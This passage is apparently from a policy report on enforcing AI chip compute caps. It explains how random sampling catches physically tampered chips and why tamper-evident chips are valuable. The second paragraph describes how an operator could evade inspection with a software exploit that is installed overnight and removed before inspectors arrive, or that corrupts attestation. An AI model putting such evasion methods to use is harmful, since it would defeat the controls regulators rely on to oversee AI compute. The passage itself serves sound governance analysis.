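Inspections work best against physical tampering. If 5% of a company's chips show signs of it, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them, whether the company owns 10,000 chips or a million. This is why CNAS considers it useful to make chips tamper-evident, so that opening or altering them leaves a permanent mark, even before they can be made tamper-proof. Physical attacks are also slow. One hobbyist spent nearly 15 hours modifying a single mining card. Even at one hour per chip, modifying 100,000 chips would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, so a company would have to divide the work among many employees and trust all of them to keep quiet.

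A software flaw is much more dangerous to a cap, because an operator could install the exploit on every machine overnight and remove it before an inspector arrived, leaving no marks for sampling to find. The regulator would have to rely on surprise speed tests, on attestation that the exploit had not also corrupted, and on fixing flaws quickly. Operators who were caught could expect large fines, and Petrie suggests that the government could also make future chip purchases depend on compliance. These threats, which hobbyists never faced, probably make a cap enforceable against most commercial operators even if the lock is imperfect, as long as the regulator actually inspects.

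That reasoning fails when the owner is a government, or a company its government protects, because inspectors then need the owner's permission to enter. The lock alone would have to stop people who can take many chips apart, steal design files and perhaps influence the factory. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers as an open research problem.
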